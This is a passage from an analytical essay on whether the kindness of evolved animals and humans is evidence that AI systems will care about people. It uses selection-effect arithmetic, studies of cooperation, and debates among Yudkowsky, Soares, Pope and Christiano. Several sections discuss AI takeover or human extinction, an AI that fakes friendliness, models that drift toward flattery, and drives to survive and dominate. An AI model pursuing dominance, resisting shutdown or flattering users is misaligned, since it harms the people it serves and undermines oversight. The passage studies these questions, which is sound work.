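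Miles's question assumes a measure under which the section is tiny and developers pick minds more or less at random. But developers are trying to build minds within that section, so its size matters less than how well they can do so. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the orthogonality thesis leaves open how hard it is to instil a particular goal. Their pessimism about machines rests on a separate claim, that gradient descent tends to instil complicated and unintended preferences. Evidence about how training shapes motives could confirm or refute that claim, but surveys of crows and apes have little bearing on it.

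## How much evidence a filtered sample still gives

Surveys of crows and apes may have little bearing on machines, but crows and apes belong to the population of intelligent lineages. Defenders of the inference can therefore concede every bias in the sample and reply that it still gives weak evidence. Eddington's fisherman is an extreme case. His net never catches short fish, so a catch of only long fish is no evidence that short ones are rare. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* contrasts this with a net that samples at random, for which a hundred long fish would be good evidence that few short ones exist. Most real filters fall between these two cases.

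### A filter that leaks

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled more than two million people and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt to the presidency, but Roosevelt won by a landslide. Bostrom (2013), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, treats the poll as a classic selection effect. Landon received about 57 percent of the replies that named either man, but only 37.5 percent of the votes cast for the two of them. A Landon voter must therefore have been about 2.2 times as likely as a Roosevelt voter to end up in the poll. This modest imbalance was enough to reverse the result, even though the poll included many Roosevelt voters.

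The same arithmetic works for lineages. Suppose that a share p of intelligent lineages has prosocial drives, and that these lineages are k times as likely as the others to yield observers. Prosocial lineages and the rest then contribute observers in the proportion pk to 1 − p, so

prosocial share of observers = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

When k is 1, there is no filter and the share is p. The table compares the hypothesis that 95 percent of intelligent lineages are prosocial with the hypothesis that 5 percent are.

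| k | Prosocial share of observers if p = 95% | Prosocial share if p = 5% | Likelihood ratio from one prosocial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 9.5% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 34.5% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 84.0% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 65.5% | 0.5% | 125 |

Without a filter, our own case would give a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1. The ratio falls to about 2.9 to 1 at k = 10 and about 1.2 to 1 at k = 100, the filter strength in the invented example about cumulative culture. It stays above 1 for any finite k.

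The last row covers the opposite filter, in which ruthless lineages yield observers more often than kind ones. This could happen if conquest creates the large, connected populations that science needs. A kind species of observers would then be stronger evidence than it would be without a filter. The link between tolerance and teaching makes a k above 1 more plausible, but nobody has measured k.

Not knowing k also weakens the evidence. If k is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the average chance of seeing a prosocial case is 97 percent under one hypothesis and 45 percent under the other. The ratio is 2.2, much closer to the 1.2 for k = 100 than to the 19 for k = 1.

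### Adding lineages

Likelihood ratios from independent cases multiply. At k = 10, three prosocial lineages give a combined ratio of about 24 to 1, which is stronger evidence than one unfiltered case. At k = 100, it takes 17 lineages to do as well.

A second lineage adds much less evidence if it is related to the first. Suppose it keeps its ancestor's motives with probability 0.9 and otherwise acquires its own independently. Without a filter, two related prosocial lineages then give a ratio of about 21 to 1, compared with 361 to 1 for two independent ones. A second lineage also adds less if both pass through the same filter and we are unsure how strong that filter is. If k is the same for both lineages and equally likely to be 1 or 100, a second prosocial lineage raises the ratio only from 2.2 to 2.7.

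These rules give strange results for the six lineages that are about as clever as a chimpanzee or a crow. This example treats great apes, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows and parrots as prosocial, and octopuses as lacking prosocial drives. It generously assumes that all six lineages are independent and entered the sample through the same filter.

| k | Each prosocial lineage | Octopuses | All six together |
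|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 for p = 95% | 19 to 1 for p = 5% | 130,000 to 1 for p = 95% |
| 10 | 2.9 to 1 for p = 95% | 125 to 1 for p = 5% | 1.6 to 1 for p = 95% |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1 for p = 95% | 304 to 1 for p = 5% | 128 to 1 for p = 5% |

The two hypotheses are that 95 percent of lineages are prosocial and that 5 percent are. Without a filter, octopuses, as an uncaring lineage, cancel exactly one of the five prosocial lineages in the sample. If prosocial lineages are 100 times as likely to pass the filter (k = 100), octopuses outweigh all five. A strong filter would let through mostly prosocial lineages under either hypothesis, so finding them is almost no evidence for either one. An uncaring lineage is much more informative, because it would be about 1 in 1,900 of the lineages that get through under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 6 under the second.

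The reversal assumes that octopuses entered the sample in the same way as the others, which is doubtful, since critics cite them for being solitary. Suppose that a critic searches 20 independent clever lineages for an uncaring one. The search has a 64 percent chance of success even if 95 percent of lineages are prosocial, and it is almost certain to succeed if only 5 percent are. Finding octopuses this way would favour the 5 percent hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1. An exception is therefore hard to weigh unless whoever cites it explains how they found it.

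The exact cancellation at k = 1 also depends on comparing 95 percent with 5 percent. If the comparison is between 95 and 50 percent, a prosocial lineage favors 95 percent by 1.9 to 1 and an uncaring one favors 50 percent by 10 to 1, so one uncaring lineage outweighs three prosocial ones.

### Whether our existence is background or evidence

All these figures for our own case are calculated on the assumption that observers exist, and concern only what those observers are like. The philosopher Elliott Sober defends this way of calculating in a different dispute, over whether physical constants that seem finely adjusted for life are evidence of a designer. Nobody could have observed constants that ruled out life, so Sober concludes that the observation is subject to a selection effect and the argument for a designer is unsound.

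*Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) objects that Sober's view would force him to reject plainly correct inferences. In a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds himself alive. If ten marksmen each miss by accident one time in ten, the chance that all ten miss is one in ten billion, and the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose. But he could never have observed his own death, so if he treats his survival as background information, it gives him no evidence about their intentions. The paper attributes this mistake to confusion about which information belongs in the background when comparing likelihoods.

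For prosocial drives, the filter matters only to someone who doesn't count the existence of observers as evidence. At k = 10, a given lineage is 6.6 times as likely to yield observers if 95 percent of lineages are prosocial as it is if 5 percent are. Multiplying that by 2.9, the likelihood ratio from finding that the observers are prosocial, gives 19. At k = 100 the two factors are 16 and 1.2, and their product is again about 19. Someone who counts the existence of observers therefore gets the full 19 to 1 whatever the filter, as people who accept the Self-Indication Assumption do when both hypotheses imply equally many intelligent lineages.

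The filtered figures seem the right ones for us, because nobody picked out the human lineage in advance, just as nobody picked Earth at random in Carter's example. The prisoner's case is different, since people could name him before the shots and wonder whether he would live. An alien astronomer who had picked out our lineage ten million years ago could use the full 19 to 1.

### One example and every example

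Filtering removes cases from a sample without making the remaining ones false. Humans therefore still show that intelligence can come with care. A single intelligent lineage without prosocial drives would refute the claim that intelligence always comes with care, even if critics had searched for years to find it.

The refutation depends on reading motives correctly. A defender of the universal claim can say that octopuses care in some way nobody has recognised, or that they aren't clever enough to count. But raising the standard for intelligence also removes evidence for the claim. If only minds capable of science count, crows, dolphins and elephants are excluded along with octopuses, and only the human lineage is left to support a law about all minds. An intelligent psychopath would be a counterexample under any standard that humans meet.

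Observing prosocial lineages can never prove that all intelligent lineages are prosocial, and each one adds only a little support. If the rival claim is that 99 percent are prosocial, it takes about 300 independent prosocial lineages, with no exceptions, to favour the universal claim by 20 to 1. If a filter makes prosocial lineages 100 times as likely to be observed as others (k = 100), it takes about 30,000.

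Even a sample with no exceptions gives little assurance that every case is the same. If every proportion of prosocial lineages from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the start, and the first 100 lineages are all prosocial, the chance that the next 100 are too is about 50 percent. For the next 10,000 it is about 1 percent. Someone confident that there are no exceptions needs another reason, such as a mechanism that would make an exception impossible.

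### Convergence as a natural experiment

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if life evolved again from an early point, the outcome would be quite different and would almost certainly not include humans. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) with many examples of convergent traits, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and concluded that something like us was close to inevitable. On his view, if evolution keeps reaching the same result from different starting points, that result probably doesn't depend on accidents of history.

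Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), accepts part of Gould's argument, because lineages that inherit the same developmental machinery may converge only on what that machinery makes easy. He thinks minds are an exception. Brains that build a picture of their surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods (insects and their relatives) and octopuses. This is good evidence that minds are a common result of evolution, but much weaker evidence that kindness is. Octopuses show little sign of kindness, and although ants and bees cooperate intensively, it is unclear whether they have any concern for one another.

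A catalogue of convergent evolution also lists only the lineages where a trait appeared. To estimate how reliably intelligence leads to care, we need to count the intelligent lineages where care did not appear too.

Shulman and Bostrom use convergence more cautiously. They treat the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as a sum over the particular ways it could be hard. A convergent case rules out some of those ways and so lowers the total, but leaves the others unchanged. By the same reasoning, a crow that feeds its companions shows that such behaviour does not require milk or a mammal's brain. It leaves open whether care for others requires group living or a history of feeding one's young, since crows have both.

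They also warn that two lineages can behave alike for different reasons, and that one of the mechanisms may be hard to extend. Their analogy is chess programs, which beat people at chess by methods that can't easily be adapted to other tasks. In his slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations for clever octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or it may be a hard step from the level of a crow, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. The same problem applies to generosity, since a bird's habit of feeding group members might never become a wider concern for others, however clever its descendants were.

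Biologists can replay evolution with bacteria. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from one strain, in identical conditions since 1988. After about 31,000 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples and found that the ability evolved again more readily from later samples, probably because earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. The other eleven populations had not evolved it, but a biologist who could see only this one could not have known that it was the exception.

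### The Copernican argument

Astronomers assume by default that we do not occupy a special place in the universe, which is known as the Copernican principle. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) apply it to consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever happens inside it. They assume that such species evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that we would be inexplicably lucky if only humans and perhaps a few other such species were conscious, so we should assume that the rest are conscious too until we have reason to doubt it.

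One objection is that everything is special in some respect, just as any particular five-card hand is very improbable. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that being special takes more than being rare. A royal flush also wins at poker, strikes people as remarkable and takes few words to describe, and they think consciousness is special in similar ways. Another objection is that the reference class is arbitrary. For example, conscious beings are unusual among things that contain carbon, including coal. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that the principle applies only where we lack evidence of a difference, and we already know that coal is not conscious.

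The principle alone does not show that most sophisticated species are conscious, since if only 10 percent were, we would need just a little luck to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober add an appeal to simplicity, arguing that if some of these species lacked consciousness, we should expect a striking difference between them and the rest.

They make this argument only for consciousness, and it works less well for prosocial drives. They require the target properties to be "few and special", which excludes having ten fingers or liking music. A species of solitary hunters might find self-reliance more remarkable than kindness, even though kindness seems special to humans. Their reference class also includes only species capable of complex cooperation, so the argument could at most show that kindness is common among cooperative species. Researchers haven't been able to study alien consciousness,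 but they have studied helping among animals, and it varies with breeding habits and infant care. By the appeal to simplicity, group living is the kind of striking difference that might separate kind species from others.

A filtered sample still gives some evidence. If only one cooperative species in a thousand were kind, our own kindness would be very unlikely, so it is some evidence against such a low figure, but it is hardly any evidence against a figure of one in ten.

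Schwitzgebel and Pober also make an exception to the default for machines that imitate people. A toy says "hello" because its makers copied a human greeting for children to recognize, so the word is no evidence that the toy means to greet anyone. They argue that large language models are largely mimics in this sense, which is another reason to discount a chatbot's friendliness, although training that rewards success in the world could change this.

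*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* draws a weaker conclusion from the same principle. It argues that at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist, that they are made of substantially different materials, and that some of these differently built species are conscious, so consciousness is possible in different materials. It should be similarly uncontroversial that minds built very differently from ours could care about others, since the orthogonality thesis already allows for it.

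### Two starting points

A likelihood ratio multiplies a person's starting odds, so two people can agree about the filter and still disagree about minds. Suppose one person thinks the 95 percent and 5 percent hypotheses are equally likely. The other gives the 95 percent hypothesis a probability of only 1 percent, because there are so many ways to design a mind.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
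|---|---|---|---|
| One prosocial case, k = 1 | 19 | 95% | 16% |
| One prosocial case, k = 10 | 2.9 | 74% | 2.8% |
| One prosocial case, k = 100 | 1.2 | 54% | 1.2% |
| Three independent prosocial cases, k = 10 | 24 | 96% | 20% |

At k = 100, our own case barely changes either person's estimate, and nearly all of their disagreement comes from their starting estimates. Both starting estimates are hard to defend. The sceptic's 1 percent assumes some measure over possible minds. The other person may have chosen even odds because people, dogs and elephants seem kind. Counting humans or elephants as evidence would then use the same cases twice.

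To go from 1 percent to 95 percent confidence, the sceptic would need 3 independent prosocial lineages without a filter, 8 with a filter of k = 10, and 44 with k = 100. Earth has about six clever lineages, and because they share ancestry, they provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

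## Arguing from how prosocial drives arise instead of counting cases

To work out that an aircraft could fly, engineers needed to know what holds a bird up, not to observe a large sample of birds. The lift on a wing is ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The formula has no term for feathers, muscles or flapping, so it applies to aircraft as well as birds. If C is 1, a 9-kilogram albatross with 0.6 square metres of wing stays up at sea level at about 15 metres per second, and a 350-tonne airliner with 525 square metres at about 103.

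Defenders of the inference from evolved minds can argue in the same way. If we knew why kindness arises in people or elephants, we could use one well-understood case to work out which other minds to expect it in, and the number of independent lineages would matter much less. A filter changes which cases we observe, but not how a mechanism works in them.

However, the law of lift describes what a wing needs and does not imply that everything that rises has wings, since balloons and rockets rise without them. A law about kindness would likewise be useful only with evidence that a new mind meets its conditions. The main candidates for such a law are kin selection, reciprocity, and empathy that comes from using one's own mind to model others.

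### Kin selection

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, applies beyond families. *Evolution of Cooperation* derives it from a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. In a fraction r of meetings, both players have the same strategy, and the other meetings are random. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns b − c. A rare defector earns nothing when it meets another defector and b when it meets a cooperator, so it averages (1 − r)b. Cooperators do better if b − c > (1 − r)b, which simplifies to rb > c.

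Suppose b is 3 and c is 1, so cooperators earn 2. If r is 0.5, a defector earns 1.5 and its strategy dies out. If r is 0.2, a defector earns 2.4 and its strategy spreads. Relatives tend to share strategies, but anything else that brings together players with the same strategy would have the same effect.

Hamilton's rule also works for machines. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* applied it to evolving robots. Their genes violated several of the usual assumptions, such as weak selection, but the rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve.

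Tests on wild animals are harder to interpret. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping to feed other parents' chicks lowers a bird's chance of survival. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* objects that studies of this kind usually start with an existing behaviour, estimate r, b and c, and check the inequality. It argues that this does not test the rule, because the result depends on how researchers define costs and benefits.

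There is also a dispute about whether the rule explains anything. In its most general form, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, it covers every case of natural selection, even those in which r is zero. In this version, b and c are regression coefficients, which describe how fitness varies with behaviour across a population. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found that cost defined this way did not match the cost that a hypothetical experiment on a social action would measure. The general version is therefore closer to a description than to a causal law like the law of lift. The narrower version makes the causal prediction that costly help can spread where it goes mostly to individuals with the same inherited tendency.

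None of these conditions requires intelligence or a primate's body. Kin selection needs heritable traits and a way for help to reach others with the same trait, and ants meet these conditions. The robots also show that evolution can produce altruism in the biologist's sense without any sign of a prosocial drive.

### Reciprocity

Animals can also benefit from helping non-relatives who will return the favour. Suppose that w is the chance that two players meet for another round. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses the standard payoffs, in which players earn R in a round if both cooperate and P if both defect, and T if they defect against a cooperator. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two players who cooperate until the other defects expect R/(1 − w) each. Someone who always defects against such a player earns T once and P afterwards,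 for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation pays better if

w > (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. If cooperating lowers one's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the condition becomes w > c/b. *Evolution of Cooperation* reaches the same inequality when w is the chance of knowing the partner's strategy in advance.

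Reciprocity is hard to start, because a lone reciprocator among defectors loses c in the first round and gets nothing back. It can spread if reciprocators are slightly clustered, so that they sometimes meet each other. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 3/4, two reciprocators who meet score an average of 8 points each. If a rare reciprocator meets another in a fraction r of its games and loses 1 point in the rest, it does better than the defectors around it when 8r > 1 − r, or r > 1/9. Without repeated meetings, Hamilton's rule would require r > 1/3. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has argued that clustering is common in nature because strategies spread from place to place, so neighbours tend to behave alike.

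Reciprocity does not take much intelligence either. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* reports that reindeer follow two simple rules when nursing one another's calves. They help those who have helped them, and they help anyone after receiving help from someone. The second rule requires no memory of individuals. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* gives examples of reciprocity in birds, mammals and even bacteria, but notes that researchers still debate how important direct reciprocity is. Intelligence matters more in large groups. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains that individuals in such groups rely on reputations because remembering every past meeting becomes impractical.

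The conditions for reciprocity therefore come mainly from social life. Reciprocity also requires partners who can repay, so it alone gives a powerful mind no reason to help a powerless one. If cooperating with a weak partner means giving up 1 and that partner can return only 0.5, the threshold for w is 2, which is impossible to meet because w is a probability.

### Empathy and the reuse of one's own mind

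The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies traces empathy to our ancestors' habit of using their own brains to predict one another. It adds that what they imagined was not perfectly separate from what they felt, which would explain why people often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe.

Some evidence for this idea comes from *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, which describes a theory in which feeling a state and seeing it in someone else activate overlapping brain areas. Several brain-imaging studies have linked this overlap to altruism. According to the theory, empathy first evolved to make parents respond to helpless young and later extended to other group members. Many species that care for helpless young respond similarly to one another's distress, so the mechanism probably does not depend on primate anatomy.

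An individual can share another's feeling without wanting to help. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, points out that an observer who catches another's distress may do nothing, or may help only to relieve its own discomfort. Or it may help because social contact is rewarding. Among the motives for helping, only concern for the other individual is a prosocial drive. *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments* describes empathy as a Russian doll, with shared emotion at the core, concern for others around it, and the ability to take another's perspective on the outside. Someone can take another's perspective without being concerned for them, as a confidence trickster may.

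The shortcut works only if the minds being predicted resemble one's own. Intelligence makes predicting others useful, but it does not guarantee that they resemble the predictor.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Where the conditions come from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Inherited traits, and help that goes mostly to others with the same trait | Natural selection and living near relatives | Costly help, with or without a motive |
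| Reciprocity | Repeated meetings, memory or reputation, and partners who can repay | Social life, with intelligence helping in large groups | Help that lasts as long as it pays |
| Empathy | Similar minds, overlapping machinery for self and others, and concern as well as shared distress | Social life and the design of the brain | Sometimes a prosocial drive |

Kin selection and reciprocity are more general than empathy, but they explain behavior rather than motives. Empathy is the best candidate for explaining a motive, but it also depends the most on how a particular kind of mind works.

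### From useful conduct to a lasting motive

de Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, describes Peony, an old chimpanzee with arthritis who sometimes struggled to climb a frame where others were grooming. A younger, unrelated female would push her up from behind. De Waal argues that biologists have answered only half of the question of altruism. Kinship and returned favours can explain why such help evolved, but they do not show what the younger female wanted.

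The biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed reciprocity as an explanation of altruism, suggested that anger at cheats could drive the behaviour, as *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* notes. He did not assume that reciprocators calculate. A creature that feels friendship or anger may keep acting on those feelings when it has nothing to gain, whereas one that calculates will stop.

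*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that evolution gave people real feelings partly because the genome is small. Natural selection had to encode everything it built in about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, but a genome that small could not contain a complete guide to lying, and early humans weren't yet clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Genes that made people real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, so it can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns and has less need of a simple solution.

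If this account is right, a lasting motive tends to appear when pretending is harder than being sincere. Many kinds of mind could meet that condition, but intelligence seems to work against it, because a cleverer agent is better at pretending. Cleverer partners are also better at catching pretenders, so the outcome depends on which ability grows faster. The account is also speculative. Lions' genomes are under similar limits, yet lions kill other males' cubs, as the same page notes, so a small genome is not enough to produce general kindness.

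### The argument that kindness is an accident

In a 2022 essay arguing that niceness is unnatural, Soares made four claims against the hope that training an AI among other agents would make it kind.

1. Other traits can do what kindness did for our ancestors. Kindness probably helped them to form alliances, but so would a record of honesty, or a mind that potential partners could easily read.
2. Human kindness has many details that depend on our ancestors' circumstances and the way our brains work. Another mind that adopted some of its partners' goals might adopt fewer of them, lose patience sooner or react to different kinds of cheating.
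3. Empathy depends on quirks of human architecture. An AI might have no single thing that corresponds to pain, so imagining a person's pain would not trigger anything like its own.
4. Reflection could remove whatever kindness a mind starts with. An AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people, but conclude from abstract game theory that kindness is inefficient and replace it with something else.

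The first claim is hard to dispute, since kin selection and reciprocity reward behaviour whatever the motive behind it. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a later summary of their case, Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to swimming, which a submarine doesn't need to do to move through water. They also suspect that human kindness depended on our ancestors' limited ability to deceive one another and to track exactly how closely they were related.

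The second claim is weaker, because the detail in human kindness does not show that a different version would be worthless. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies a simpler core of kindness, which is giving some weight to what others want because they want it. An alien that did this might be a good neighbour even if its rules about patience and cheating were unfamiliar. Soares would reply that small differences matter a great deal once one party has enough power to remake the other's world.

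### What a single human life can show

AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think this argument relies on the wrong process. In their view, evolution produced a genome that builds a learning system, and each person's values form as that system learns rather than coming directly from evolution. They see people as evidence about how learning can produce care for others, and there are billions of people to study.

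Pope compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, where the Wright brothers studied birds but didn't have to evolve them again. Turner gives the example of people born blind, who presumably miss out on many rewards that the brain gives for sights but, as far as he knows, care about others just as much as sighted people do. If so, care can survive a large change in the rewards that shape it, which would be surprising if care were a fragile accident. But blind people still have human brains and human families, so the example is little evidence about minds that have neither.

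A reviewer of Turner and Pope's work makes a related point against Soares's second claim. Once we know how a mind works, knowing how it evolved doesn't help us predict its behavior. If human kindness depends on modelling others with the same circuits as oneself, engineers know what to build and can build it without DNA or a limited food supply. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks kindness requires primate ancestry. But it concedes Soares's main conclusion, because a feature that engineers must deliberately build doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and the reviewer agrees that kindness will not appear by default.

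The same reviewer disputes the claim about reflection. An agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, should avoid resolving its inner conflicts in any way it expects to destroy that value. The risky period is before the agent approves of the value. So to last, a prosocial drive must become one of the standards the mind uses to judge changes to itself, and nobody has shown how to make this happen reliably.

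Supporters of the learning approach have also tried to measure how difficult the task is. If one person in n is kind enough to trust with great power, picking out such a person takes log₂(n) yes-or-no decisions, or about 10 for one in 1,000. A sceptic estimated that between one in 10 and one in 100 million people would reliably treat weaker beings well, which gives between 3 and 27 decisions. Even 27 is small, but the calculation starts with a population of humans, so it measures how much kindness varies between people. It does not show how hard it would be to reach the human range from a non-human starting point.

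Pope later argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI development in general. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow the training that kept its goals in line. Animals learn over billions of small steps during their lives, but nearly everything they learned is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. AI training keeps what the system has learned. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if we can never cite a case once we understand its mechanism, we would have to throw out most arguments from similar cases. Pope replied in the comments with his example of an invented car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. If the company's reasons for doing this are unlike those of any other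 carmaker, we can't learn anything about the rest of the industry from its failures.

Pope's principle is right for kindness too. If we understand the mechanism behind a conclusion, we can extend the conclusion to minds that share the mechanism, but not to minds that lack it. Kin selection and reciprocity among our ancestors are weak evidence about a system trained by gradient descent on text. Learning within a lifetime is closer to that kind of training, but nobody knows which parts of human learning produce care. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* proposes to find out by studying why we come to trust some people. A sceptic of the proposal replied that pointing to trustworthy people merely moves the hard part of the problem to them. Its author agreed that we don't know why we trust them, and thought this was the reason to investigate.

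### Kindness to the weak

Soares returned to the subject in 2023 with *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In a long exchange under it, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the possibility that a powerful AI would care about weaker beings just enough to leave them alone when doing so took almost none of its resources. He argued that people would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and asked why humans should be such an extreme exception.

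Human concern for animals suggests that a motive can extend beyond the conditions that produced it, since neither reciprocity nor close kinship directly explains that concern. Critics point out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so other desires can easily outweigh a small amount of care.

Christiano also answered the charge that humans notice their own odd traits and then assume that they are common. He argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, so the question is not a product of human peculiarities. He concluded that no selection effect undermines the inference. His argument addresses the choice of question but does not consider which species are likely to ask it. If cumulative culture arises more easily in caring lineages, most species that wonder about their AI will be kind, and human kindness will be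 weaker evidence than he assumed.

Christiano's best argument starts from Yudkowsky's explanation of human kindness, which lists many separate factors, including traded favours, empathy and religion. Suppose there are ten such factors, and each independently has an even chance of being present in another species. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, 99.9 percent of species will have some. If all ten are necessary, only 0.1 percent will. Christiano thinks each factor contributes separately, so a longer list makes some kindness more likely. Soares thinks that caring about weaker beings in a way that is good for them requires many things to go right together. They disagree about how the causes combine, and counting more species of ape would not settle that.

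Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would do it that way. He suspected that humans who met young aliens would teach them the meaning of friendship instead of giving them what they wanted. Christiano replied that ordinary people who try to help and find that the recipients hate it will try something else. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than he had before that an AI would keep existing humans around and alter them to suit itself.

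In the *Transcript* of a question session for the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky says that a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs someone to write all of Windows 11. Similarly, making an AI care slightly would be as hard as making it care completely. This holds if care is a complicated program that someone must write in full, but it is less convincing if Carlsmith is right that the core of care is simple. Horses survive because some people like them, as Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and nobody had to get human feelings about horses exactly right.

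Yudkowsky and Soares's most recent answer, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), gives examples of how a small preference for "free people getting what they want" could turn out badly. An AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its preferences would also interact with each other. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that cause the most suffering, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them. These examples show that weak care is not automatically safe, but they don't show that most forms of it would be disastrous, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them and do not offer them as predictions.

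In *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, but thinks people might be able to design one to be humble and cautious. His argument depends on designers knowing how to produce the motives they want, not on how kindness evolved. For prosocial drives, designers have nothing as dependable as the equation for lift that engineers use to design aircraft.

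## The same objections applied to selfish and dominant drives

The argument that intelligence brings a wish to dominate has the same weaknesses as the argument for kindness, because both draw on the same sample of evolved minds. Chimpanzees form alliances to overthrow a leader, and people have fought wars throughout recorded history, but these cases are weak evidence that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to take control.

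The bias is even stronger for the drive to survive. Natural selection removes lineages whose members don't find food or avoid danger long enough to reproduce, so nearly every evolved mind tries to stay alive. This would be true whether 99 percent of possible minds had a survival drive or only 1 percent did. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore about 1, as with Eddington's net, and we can't conclude that intelligence produces the drive, however many animals we see trying to stay alive.

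A wish to dominate is less universal. An animal can outrank others only if it keeps meeting them, so group living may explain why clever animals often compete for rank, just as it may explain why they care for one another. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, have no desire to dominate. This slightly overstates the case, because adult males fight over females, but orangutans have nothing like the politics of a chimpanzee group.

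### Machines that did not evolve

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe optimists as concluding that evolved aliens might threaten us but machines we build would not, because natural selection did not shape them.

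The psychologist Steven Pinker reasons similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goals come from elsewhere. In humans, they come from natural selection, which is competitive. He also cites women as an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. One real exception would refute the claim that all intelligent minds have this urge, but some women have ruled empires and started wars, so the example shows at most a difference of degree.

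LeCun, Zador and Pinker are consistent as long as they don't also cite clever, caring animals as evidence that machines will be kind. Their argument removes one reason to expect machines to seek dominance, but something other than evolution might still produce that drive. Likewise, critics of the kindness argument can't conclude that a machine will be callous merely because it has no evolutionary history of caring for young.

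### Values without a survival drive

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things must constantly rebuild themselves to survive. Natural selection therefore gave them internal signals, such as pain and bitter tastes, that steer them away from harm before it kills them. A language model has nothing comparable. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to get the power back. Developers keep the models that users find helpful, so Heylighen expects models to flatter people rather than try to conquer them.

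He also uses organisms to argue that intelligence can't be separated from values. This seems to conflict with his claim that machines can be intelligent without organisms' values. If intelligence comes with survival drives, he can't assume that machines will have one without the other.

The two steps are consistent if the lesson from organisms is only that an intelligent system needs *some* values. Heylighen argues for this without relying on animals. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many to examine, so any intelligent system needs a way to select what matters. Computer scientists and philosophers call this the frame problem. The values a system uses to make that selection can then depend on where it came from. Organisms got theirs from natural selection, and language models get theirs from human writing and from training on people's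 reactions.

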